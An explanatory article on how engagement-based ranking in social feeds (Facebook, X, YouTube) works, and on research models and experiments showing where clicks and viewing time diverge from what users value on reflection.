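# Click and engagement optimisation and user autonomy

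## How a feed learns from clicks what to show

Engagement optimisation means choosing what each user of a feed or video site sees by predicting what that user will respond to. "Engagement" covers the responses a platform can log, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Engineers call it engagement-based ranking when a system orders items by the engagement it predicts from each user. Large social platforms generally combine some form of it with other things, such as spam filters and survey answers.

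Critics object that logged behaviour is an uncertain guide to what people want. Someone can click on a headline and regret it ten seconds later, and the regret won't appear in the log. If the platform then fills her feed with similar headlines, it is fair to ask how far she is still choosing what she reads. This is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's choices by desires and reasons that one can endorse as one's own. A person can fall short of autonomy without being forced, by acting on an impulse that she would disown if she stopped to think.

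### One ranking cycle

Each time a user opens the app, the platform runs through roughly the same steps. Facebook (2021) described them in an engineering post that is now dated, though the outline still fits newer systems.

The system first collects candidate posts. Facebook's News Feed collected posts that friends, groups and pages had shared since the user's last login, older posts she had never scrolled down to, and posts her friends had since started discussing in the comments. These averaged more than 1,000 per user per day. A lightweight model cut them to about 500 so that the larger, more compute-intensive neural networks had fewer posts to process. X, formerly Twitter, also searches well beyond the accounts a user follows. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's explanation of the code that X released in August 2026, X gathers a few thousand posts for each new request, keeps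 50 after scoring them and shows 35.

Models then estimate how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each candidate post, from clicking and commenting to hiding it. They use signals, which are recorded facts such as the post's age, how often the user has interacted with its author and how other people have responded to it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models in its undated public account of the Facebook feed. One signal compares a web domain's popularity on Facebook with its popularity on the internet as a whole. Facebook's 2019 Click-Gap signal is based on the same kind of comparison.

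The system then combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Afterwards it makes some adjustments, partly to keep the feed varied. On X, for example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%.

As the user scrolls, the platform logs what she does. Each item shown to her becomes a training example that pairs the signals at that moment with whether she clicked, whether she commented and how many seconds she spent viewing it. Engineers retrain the models on these examples to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. New activity can also affect the ranking much sooner than retraining allows. Facebook wanted its ranking to reflect likes from a minute earlier, and X's model uses a user's recent interactions alongside a longer-lasting representation of her.

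The log contains responses only to items that the system showed. If a model underrates some kind of post, few people see posts of that kind, so there is little data to correct the model. To partly remedy this, X's code can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in the feed, where it has some chance of drawing a response.

### From predictions to a score

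The formula that joins the predictions is simple:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{actions}} \left(\text{weight} \times \text{predicted probability}\right)$$

In 2021, Facebook published a formula that scores a post by adding up the predicted probabilities of actions such as clicks and comments, each multiplied by a weight. The explanatory file that xAI, the company that publishes X's code, issued in early 2026 contains the same sum. The models learn the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights, such as how much a predicted comment should count compared with a predicted click. Facebook said that it used surveys to guide that choice.

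Suppose a user could see two posts about her city's budget. One is a sober article with the headline "Council approves 3% rise in water charges". The other links to "You won't guess what the council just did to your bill". The probabilities below are invented. The last column gives the chance that she would say in a survey that the post was worth her time.

| Post | Click | Comment | "Worth your time" |
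|---|---|---|---|
| Sober article | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Teasing headline | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Let a click have weight 1, a comment 5 and the survey answer 0. The sober article scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 and the teasing headline 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.40, so the tease goes on top by a wide margin. Now raise the survey weight from 0 to 1. The article gains 0.60 and reaches 0.70, while the tease gains only 0.15 and reaches 0.55. The order has flipped. (The switch happens at a survey weight of two thirds, where both posts score 0.50.)

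The posts, the user and the predictions were the same in both calculations. Only the weights differed, so the choice of weights determines what users see. Even a perfectly accurate model would not determine the right order, because someone would still have to decide how much a comment is worth compared with a survey answer.

In August 2026, X published the weights in its ranking formula but left out the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule violations, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Social Media Today listed the main weights, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the same code, gives those for clicks, opened links and viewing time.

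| Predicted action on X, August 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
| Open a link | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Press "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights in the table multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this distinction was missed in a widely shared claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure obtained by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are rare, and X gives rare actions larger weights so that they have a noticeable effect on the sum. If the model predicts a 1 in 5,000 chance of a report and a 1 in 10 chance of a like, the report contributes about −0.047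 and the like +0.05, so they nearly cancel. A large weight therefore partly reflects how much X cares about an action and partly corrects for how rare the action is, and the two can't be separated using the table alone.

The weights also change over time. After Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms tend to change their weights often, and that Twitter had already done so once since the release. According to a reading relayed at the time by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a predicted reply then carried 54 times the weight of a predicted like, compared with ten times in August 2026. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that after August the weight for "not interested" changed to −55.72 and the weight for a like to 0.708. If he is right, the penalty grew in absolute terms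 but shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times the weight to about 79.

Several commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. That is a fair objection to treating the table as an audit, but it matters less for understanding the method, since Facebook described the same kind of sum five years earlier.

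### What a click is evidence of

Click-through rate is the share of an item's showings that end in a click on it, so 200 clicks in 1,000 showings is a rate of 20%. The predicted click in the formula is in effect a click-through rate for one person. It depends heavily on the headline and picture, because those are most of what she has seen when she decides whether to click. Viewing time builds up after the click, so it reflects more of the item itself. Meta notes that predicted watching time may be the stronger sign of value for a video, and a predicted click for a link to an article. For people who never press "like", time spent reading may be more useful than either.

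Meta calls likes, comments and reshares explicit signals, and viewing an implicit one. More generally, engineers call feedback explicit when the user sends a signal on purpose, and implicit when the platform infers her interest from what she does. This distinction is about how the data arise, not about kinds of preference. A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she did. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, for instance when asked in a survey or by pressing "not interested". Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after thinking about it. A like is explicit feedback, but it is still engagement, and someone may like a cousin's post just to be polite.

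No platform can log a reflective preference. Stated preferences are imperfect evidence of it, since people answer in a hurry or give the answer that flatters them. The engagement–value gap is the difference between the items that get the most engagement from a person and the items she would value on reflection. In the invented example, the teasing headline gets much more engagement but, if the survey answer is a fair guide, the reader would value it less on reflection.

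Ziv Epstein, who led a study of 715 X users, gives a simple reason why platforms rely so much on engagement in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which is that it is easy to measure. Every scroll produces engagement data, whereas a survey interrupts the user and reaches few people, so a platform has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta does this with its "worth your time" surveys. But Meta also groups its prediction models by how well they indicate value. The top group, which it uses most often, predicts clicks, viewing time and shares, and the "worth your time" prediction is in a lower group. On X, all the positive weights in the table are for engagement, while stated preferences count as negatives, mainly through the "not interested" button.

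### How the targets changed

Platforms have long known that clicks are a misleading signal, and have changed their targets more than once as a result. YouTube's suggestions and search originally favoured videos that drew views, and a view began with a click. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks but that viewers then abandoned, and it mentioned cleavage in thumbnails as an example. It changed suggested videos in March 2012 and search some months later. The new target was watch time, specifically how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. Creators could not do better simply by making videos shorter so that more people finished them.

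YouTube reported that total viewing time rose at once, with "less clicking, more watching", and reasoned that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found. That is an inference from revealed preference, and the rise in viewing time doesn't test it, because YouTube had set out to raise viewing time. The company also said openly that it had a commercial motive, since more viewing meant more revenue for its partners.

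Watch time addressed the problem of videos that people click and abandon, but not of videos that hold people by being extreme. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said the target rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. The critics made an accusation without measuring the effect, but YouTube was evidently no longer content with counting minutes. According to *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a page by the video-analytics vendor Tubular Labs, YouTube has since added viewer surveys, likes and shares to the signals it uses.

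By 2017 Facebook's models predicted comments, reading time, whether a user would watch a video to the end and whether she would call a story informative. Users still complained of disappointment after clicking, according to the publisher guidelines reproduced in Nieman Lab's *Are you a low-quality web page?* (2017). Facebook responded by demoting links to pages with little content and warning publishers against headlines that withhold the one fact the reader needs. It also demoted links that a tiny group of people shared in vast numbers every day. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, announced that change in *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed* and gave clickbait, sensationalism and misinformation as the reasons. These measures dealt with particular kinds of bad link and did not change the feed's general target.

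In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from finding relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Mosseri explained that the system would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with her friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would become more prominent, and posts from publishers and brands less so. Facebook wanted to reduce passive consumption, in which people scroll through videos and articles without talking to anyone. By the end of that month, Fortune reported that changes to the feed had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5%. Zuckerberg said this reduction would make the company stronger in the long run.

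A platform that gives up 5% of its users' time is not simply maximising minutes, but comments and shares are also engagement. A formula that rewards them counts a quarrel as much as a friendly exchange unless the platform adds another measure to tell them apart. CSMaP's post likened X's 2023 weighting of replies to Facebook's 2018 scheme. Such weighting can favour posts that users disagree with, and Epstein and his colleagues found that X users were more likely to engage with those posts. Authors also learn to write posts designed to get replies. X now labels posts that appear to push people into replying, sharing or clicking, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had turned on this exclusion.

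## Why people click on things they do not value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can make its users worse off even if it doesn't care about advertising revenue and wants only to please them. They trace the gap between engagement and value to a faulty inference from what people do to what they want. The platform has to judge what pleases users mostly from their behaviour, so it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. The gap would exist without commercial motives, though they may widen it.

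In their example, a guest at a party sits next to a bowl of potato chips and, before she knows it, has eaten nearly all of them. The host notices and refills the bowl. She may be delighted, or she may have been hoping, even as she reached for the last few, that he would move the bowl away. The host can't tell which from how much she ate, and if he guesses wrong, refilling the bowl makes things worse. If it had held salad, he could have refilled it without worrying. So neither "always refill" nor "never serve chips" is a good rule, and he needs to know which foods people keep eating after they stop wanting them. A platform has the same problem on a much larger scale. It has so much content to choose from, and can choose in such fine detail, that it resembles a host who can engineer each chip to make people eat as many as possible.

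Weak self-control is only one reason why people click on things they don't value. People with good self-control may also click because a headline promised something that the article doesn't contain. Or they may react to a post out of anger or curiosity without wanting to see more like it, while the platform records the reaction as interest. These causes call for different remedies. A reminder to take a break, for example, may help someone who can't stop scrolling, but it doesn't help a reader who was misled by a headline.

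### A session with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves who share a session. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the whole session. The names come from psychology, but the idea comes from economists who study self-control, and the model doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain works. The user goes through items one at a time, and four numbers determine how her session turns out:

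- v is the average value to system 2 of an item that it still wants.
- W is the outside option, meaning what she would have gained by spending that item's time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that she carries on regardless of what system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

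After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. This does no harm while system 2 would choose to continue anyway. The harm starts once further items have no value to system 2. She then loses W on each one, but can't leave until an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

System 2 wants a first item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). By the same reasoning, the average number of unwanted items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). A wanted item leaves her better off by v − W on average and an unwanted one leaves her worse off by W, which gives the two formulas of the model:

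$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items on average, and each leaves her better off by 1. The table shows what happens if the platform finds content that is increasingly moreish but otherwise the same.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
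| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | +2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees what system 1 will do there. In the last row, where p = 0.9, she would go through 14 items and end up 4 worse off, so she does best to stay away, and her engagement is zero.

As p rises from 0 to 5/6, the average session doubles from 5 items to 10, and every experiment along the way looks like a success to the platform. Slightly above 5/6, the user leaves, which looks baffling from the platform's side. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value reaches zero. They compare her sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and suggest that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

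In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, very moreish content drives users away because they can foresee a bad session and choose not to return. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for simulated users who mix habit with planning. Its engagement-maximising recommender earned a reward whenever a user accepted what it offered. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into overuse, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually drifted away to healthier activities. Few users of either kind ended up balancing social media with those activities. The two models probably differ because habit helps decide whether Livella's users come back, whereas in Kleinberg's model a far-sighted system 2 decides alone. Neither team fitted its model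 to real users, so the disagreement remains open.

### Why she can't simply refuse

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how hard it would be for a user to train a recommender by turning down items she dislikes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The earlier Kleinberg model is a special case of this one.

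One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when she accepts a recommendation she plays ten of the singer's songs but only four calm ones. If she always accepts both, a system that maximises listening gains nothing by playing her anything calm. For calm music to produce more listening, she has to accept the singer less than four times in ten while still accepting all the calm music, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed somewhat, and she benefits only later, when the recommendations improve. Other users also affect what she is offered, because the system starts from an estimate based on all of them, and many may want the songs she is trying to avoid.

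Shirali proves that there is a critical planning horizon in this situation. Users who look further ahead than this horizon can steer the system towards what they want, while the rest end up with whatever serves the system's objective. The horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can press a button that takes a moment's effort and brings no direct reward, because they can then signal a lack of interest without ending the session. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind of signal. The proof assumes that the system already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and responds optimally to it. It shows how much foresight users would need under these assumptions, but not how much they have in practice.

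Self-control also affects which item a person picks. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives every item two scores for each user, one for enrichment (what she gains from it) and one for temptation (how strongly it attracts her at the moment of choice). She picks the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. Suppose her weights are 0.4 for enrichment and 0.6 for temptation. A documentary with scores of 10 and 2 gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and a thriller with scores of 4 and 8 gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4. She watches the thriller, although the documentary would have given her two and a half times as much enrichment.

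A platform shouldn't necessarily recommend only documentaries, because people leave worthy items alone when something more tempting is within reach, including things the platform doesn't control. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still posted DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues think their model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose an item before watching it, better than it suits X or Facebook, where people have more or less consumed a post by the time they have seen it.

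### When more engagement means more value

In the table above, more engagement always meant less value, but only because p was the one number that changed. Suppose the platform starts from the second row, with p = 0.5, and finds content that people stay interested in for longer, which raises q from 0.8 to 8/9. The user now wants nine items on average and sits through one unwanted item, so her session is 10 items long and worth +8 to her. The session at p = 5/6 was also 10 items long but was worth nothing. A platform that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

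More often, several of the numbers will change together, since people often enjoy the content that grips them. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while W and q stay at 1 and 0.8. As p rises from zero, the user's net value rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 near p = 0.55, where an average session has about six items, and then falls. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.905, where a session has between 14 and 15 items and no net value to her. In this case some moreishness benefits her, and the platform's mistake is to keep adding it after the peak.

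Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the full set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach with the content available to it. (A manifold is a mathematician's word for a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.) The platform moves around on this shape when it changes something that it can observe, such as the topic or length of its videos, but it never sees p, q or v. They then compare the point on the manifold with the most engagement and the point with the most value. Where the two differ in both respects, they prove, at least one of these things must be true of the most engaging content:

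- it has a higher p, so it is more moreish; or
- it has a higher q and a lower v, so it holds system 2's interest for longer but gives less per item.

The second possibility does not require weakness of will. Raghavan (2022), in a summary also titled *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describes someone looking for a tutorial video. Say that one clear video would be worth 4 to her, or a net 3 after subtracting the outside option of 1. If the platform offers only muddled videos, she may need four of them, each worth 1.5, or a net 0.5, for a net total of 2. Her engagement has quadrupled and her net value has dropped by a third, without System 1 playing any part.

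There is also a favourable result. If no content on the manifold is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item, the user loses little when the platform maximises engagement. Write a for the highest p on the manifold, and suppose that every item's average value lies within b of some typical value v₀. Then the loss is at most

$$2bT + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where T is the average session length at the point that is best for the user. With a and b both at 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, she loses at most about 0.6 out of a possible 5 or so. This is the salad case, in which the host can go on refilling the bowl.

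Platforms can mix more moreish content with less moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a feed draws at random from several sources, its p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs, where p is the probability that an item is moreish. If half of a feed with p = 0.9 is replaced with content whose p is 0.1, and v and q stay the same, the feed's p falls to 0.5 and the average number of unwanted items falls from nine to one. The drop is so large because only an unbroken run of moreish items keeps the user there. A reminder to take a break also lowers p, while autoplay raises it without any change to the content.

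This does not establish which real feeds are chips and which are salad. Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p, q or v for any platform, leaving that to empirical work. They suggest some warning signs, such as a fall in the number of visitors while those who remain stay longer. Their model also treats the items in a session as independent draws and the user as unchanging, so it leaves out habits that build up over months. The model assumes that system 2's interest stops at a random moment, but they also tested a version in which it fades steadily, and the model behaved similarly. They count system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a philosophical assumption that no data could settle.

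### Promises that the item doesn't keep

Suppose a headline leads a reader to expect an article worth 3 to her, but the article is worth only 0.5. She will click on it rather than on an honest headline for an article worth 2. Her choice was sensible given what she expected, so it doesn't show a lack of self-control, but in the click data she appears to prefer the worse article. Measuring viewing time catches some of these cases because disappointed readers leave, which is why YouTube switched to it in 2012. It is less effective when a video delays its promised revelation until the last minute.

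Previews can also tempt people without deceiving them. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a page of thumbnails, where system 1 picks the first one that appeals to it and system 2 chooses only if none does. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, then system 1 makes the choice 20% of the time on a page with one thumbnail, 67% with five and 89% with ten. A longer menu therefore gives system 2 better options but fewer chances to choose among them. A platform that chooses menu length by testing for engagement will therefore tend to offer more options than is best for the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which a longer menu makes the user pickier, so that she consumes less and gains more.

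*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational titles. Both attract engagement, but tricks are easier to produce and make the item worse for the user. She refuses any item that leaves her worse off than going without it. In one version of the model, an item's value to her is its quality minus its tricks plus a baseline of 1, and its engagement score is quality plus tricks. An item with no effort of either kind is worth 1 to her and scores 0. An item with 0.5 of quality and 1.5 of tricks is worth 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0 to her and scores 2, so it ranks higher.

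In this model, creators add just enough quality to make their tricks tolerable, so tricks and quality rise together and even good articles come with clickbait headlines. Users can be worse off under engagement-based ranking than if the platform recommended items at random. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to add tricks or quality, but users at least get the baseline. Immorlica and colleagues also find cases in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because creators respond to whatever the platform rewards.

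Neither of these models includes a reader who is fooled by a headline. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users can judge an item's quality and tricks before consuming it, and system 2 in the thumbnail model knows what each option is worth to it. The models explain why a platform that rewards clicks will attract tempting packaging. The better evidence for outright deception is the complaints about abandoned videos and disappointing links that led YouTube and Facebook to change their rankings.

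### Reactions that count as interest

Someone who sees a false claim about her town's hospital may get angry and write a careful reply to correct it. She hasn't lost control of herself or been misled, and on reflection she may well be glad she replied. But she didn't mean to ask for ten more posts like that one, and a system that gives positive weight to replies will treat her reply as that request. Curiosity works the same way. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but few would like more crashes on their route. In these cases people need not regret what they did, and the error is entirely in how the platform interprets it.

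Platforms make this error more likely when they record different reactions as the same thing. Immorlica and colleagues point out that Twitter's ranking counted a retweet with an added comment the same as a plain retweet. People often retweet with a comment to attack what they are quoting. An author could therefore gain as much from an offensive post that drew hostile comments as from a good post that people shared approvingly, and writing a few provocative words takes less work than checking facts.

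*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this problem. Fast, emotional reactions are more common than considered judgements and vary less between people. This makes them easier to predict, so ranking models become especially good at finding what triggers them. People also pay more attention to bad news than to good, since ignoring a threat can be disastrous, so anger and fear are particularly reliable reactions. Lerman recommends that researchers distinguish between what people do, what they prefer and what they value, because these can differ even when people are acting rationally.

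The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper without new data, and it has a weak step. A model may predict angry replies very well and still cause no harm if the platform gives replies little weight.

Some evidence suggests that anger and approval are hard to separate in engagement logs. Immorlica and colleagues analysed ratings by 1,730 Twitter users of posts in their own feeds and found that posts with angrier authors tended to have more favourites, Twitter's old name for likes. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 would be a perfect match. They used favourites to measure quality and took the result as support for their prediction that tricks and quality go together. But favourites are also a form of engagement, so the result fits a simpler explanation equally well, that anger attracts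 favourites.

### Clicks that hide how much people care

Even if people had perfect self-control, every headline were honest and every reaction were sincere, a click on one of several items would be evidence that the user preferred it to the others, but not of how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that this limitation alone can leave users much worse off.

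In their model, a platform shows two items per visit, and the user always takes the one she values most, or leaves if she values leaving more. Popular items have a typical value of 1 for everybody. Niche items are typically worth (1 − f)/f to fans, who make up a small fraction f of users, and −1 to everyone else. If 5% of users are fans, they value niche items at 19. Averaged over all users, a niche item is worth zero, the same as the typical value of leaving. Values vary randomly around these figures, so the same person doesn't always make the same choice.

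The platform can find out who the fans are only by showing people niche items. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never do this and will always show everyone two popular items. A user offered two popular items picks one of them on about 84% of visits. If the platform swaps one for a niche item, that figure drops to about 76% for non-fans. It could rise to nearly 100% for fans, but there are too few of them to offset the drop. Yet each fan gains so much value from being found that the average over all users rises by about 1 per visit, from 1.86 to 2.86, however rare the fans are.

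Besbes and colleagues then test a policy that starts by showing everyone one popular and one niche item. It continually estimates the chance that the user is a fan and stops showing niche items once that estimate falls below its starting point. For most people this happens after a single visit. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, in the limiting case where fans are very rare. The first column is the discount factor, the weight the platform gives each visit relative to the one before it.

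| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the current visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A fairly patient platform could thus give its users about 50% more value while losing about 0.1% of its engagement, without measuring value. This is the most encouraging result among the models discussed here, because it suggests that a platform need not choose between its users' good and its own engagement.

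However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that niche items have an average value of zero. Under this assumption, the rarer fans of niche items are, the more they value them, and nearly all of the extra value goes to these fans. If 5% of users valued niche items at 3 rather than 19, finding every one of them would raise the average by only about 5%, by the model's own formula for value. Besbes and colleagues relaxed some assumptions in simulations where the platform knew none of the values in advance. It showed users a mix for a while, then stuck with whichever type each user had picked more often. Exploring still reduced engagement only slightly and added a lot of value when the platform was patient and few people liked niche items. The simulations left out users who tire of what they have been watching and users with inconsistent preferences, so the model doesn't cover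 people who can't stop.

Optimising for clicks also relies on the assumption that popular items deserve to be popular. Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists on a page that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, and different songs became hits in otherwise identical versions of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, did little to predict its popularity. Some of the hits had just been lucky early on, and a platform that ranked songs by downloads would have kept recommending them.

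## What experiments have found about feeds and stated wishes

Kleinberg and colleagues did not determine which real feeds are like chips and which are like salad. Since nobody can observe reflective preferences directly, researchers ask people what they want to see or what they care about, and compare the answers with what a feed shows them.

### What Twitter users wanted from two timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study in which 806 American users of Twitter (now X) answered questions about tweets from two versions of their own timeline. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them, and covered the page so that they didn't see the tweets before being asked about them. The baseline was a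 reverse-chronological timeline of the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, which the researchers collected at the same time.

Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Similarly, many people suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to extreme channels, but researchers later found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Comparing a person's ranked timeline with a chronological one from the same day controls for whom they follow, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking.

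Participants rated about 20 tweets in all, with tweets from the two timelines mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown others like it, which emotions the author expressed, and which emotions they felt. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether the author was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary within the chronological timeline.

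| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry (all tweets) | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy (all tweets) | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
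| Reader's feelings about her own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of +0.75 would mean that a tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70 times in 100. An effect of +0.06 would mean that users preferred the ranked tweet only about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they would prefer the ranked one about 45 times in 100.

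Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one, so the ranking was a success by revealed preference. But although the system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each user, it hardly did better than sorting by time when judged by users' stated preferences, and it did worse for political tweets. Sorting by time should be easy to beat, since it doesn't consider what a tweet is about.

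Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions in the survey, which were anger, sadness and anxiety. Anger increased much more than the rest.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). The timing was also unusual, because Twitter had a new owner, Elon Musk. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. To correct for the political imbalance, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in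 the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted also gained visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating material. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for Musk's attention, verification and posting style. Some of what the audit found may therefore be specific to Twitter under Musk, although the gains for agitating accounts fit the general pattern.

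### Ranking the same tweets by survey answers

Milli and colleagues also tried a third timeline in an exploratory analysis, one they had not registered in advance. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them, then took the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the 20 or so, breaking ties at random.

The new timeline was bound to do well on stated preference, because it was selected using users' answers. Its other differences from Twitter's ranking are more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

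Most of the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Her feed would have seemed calmer but been no fairer. Readers felt about the same towards the two parties as they did after seeing the engagement-based timeline.

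This drawback complicates the idea that people want conflict on impulse but balance on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may see favouring their own race as a bias to correct but favouring their own party as a considered position. If so, a system that follows their stated wishes will reinforce their party loyalties.

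This drawback may be avoidable. With only three possible answers for about 20 tweets, many tweets must tie, and a platform can break the ties in any way without contradicting users' answers. When Milli and colleagues broke them in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. They also point out that about half of the small pool had already been selected for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if more were available. A platform has thousands of candidate posts, though it would have to predict most users' answers.

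### The values people hold and the values a feed amplifies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave 715 X users a questionnaire about their basic values, which are a more stable measure than quick verdicts on single tweets. The questionnaire covered 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Schwartz, including caring, tradition and hedonism. The participants were active American users in September and October 2024, and the researchers matched them to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values that posts expressed.

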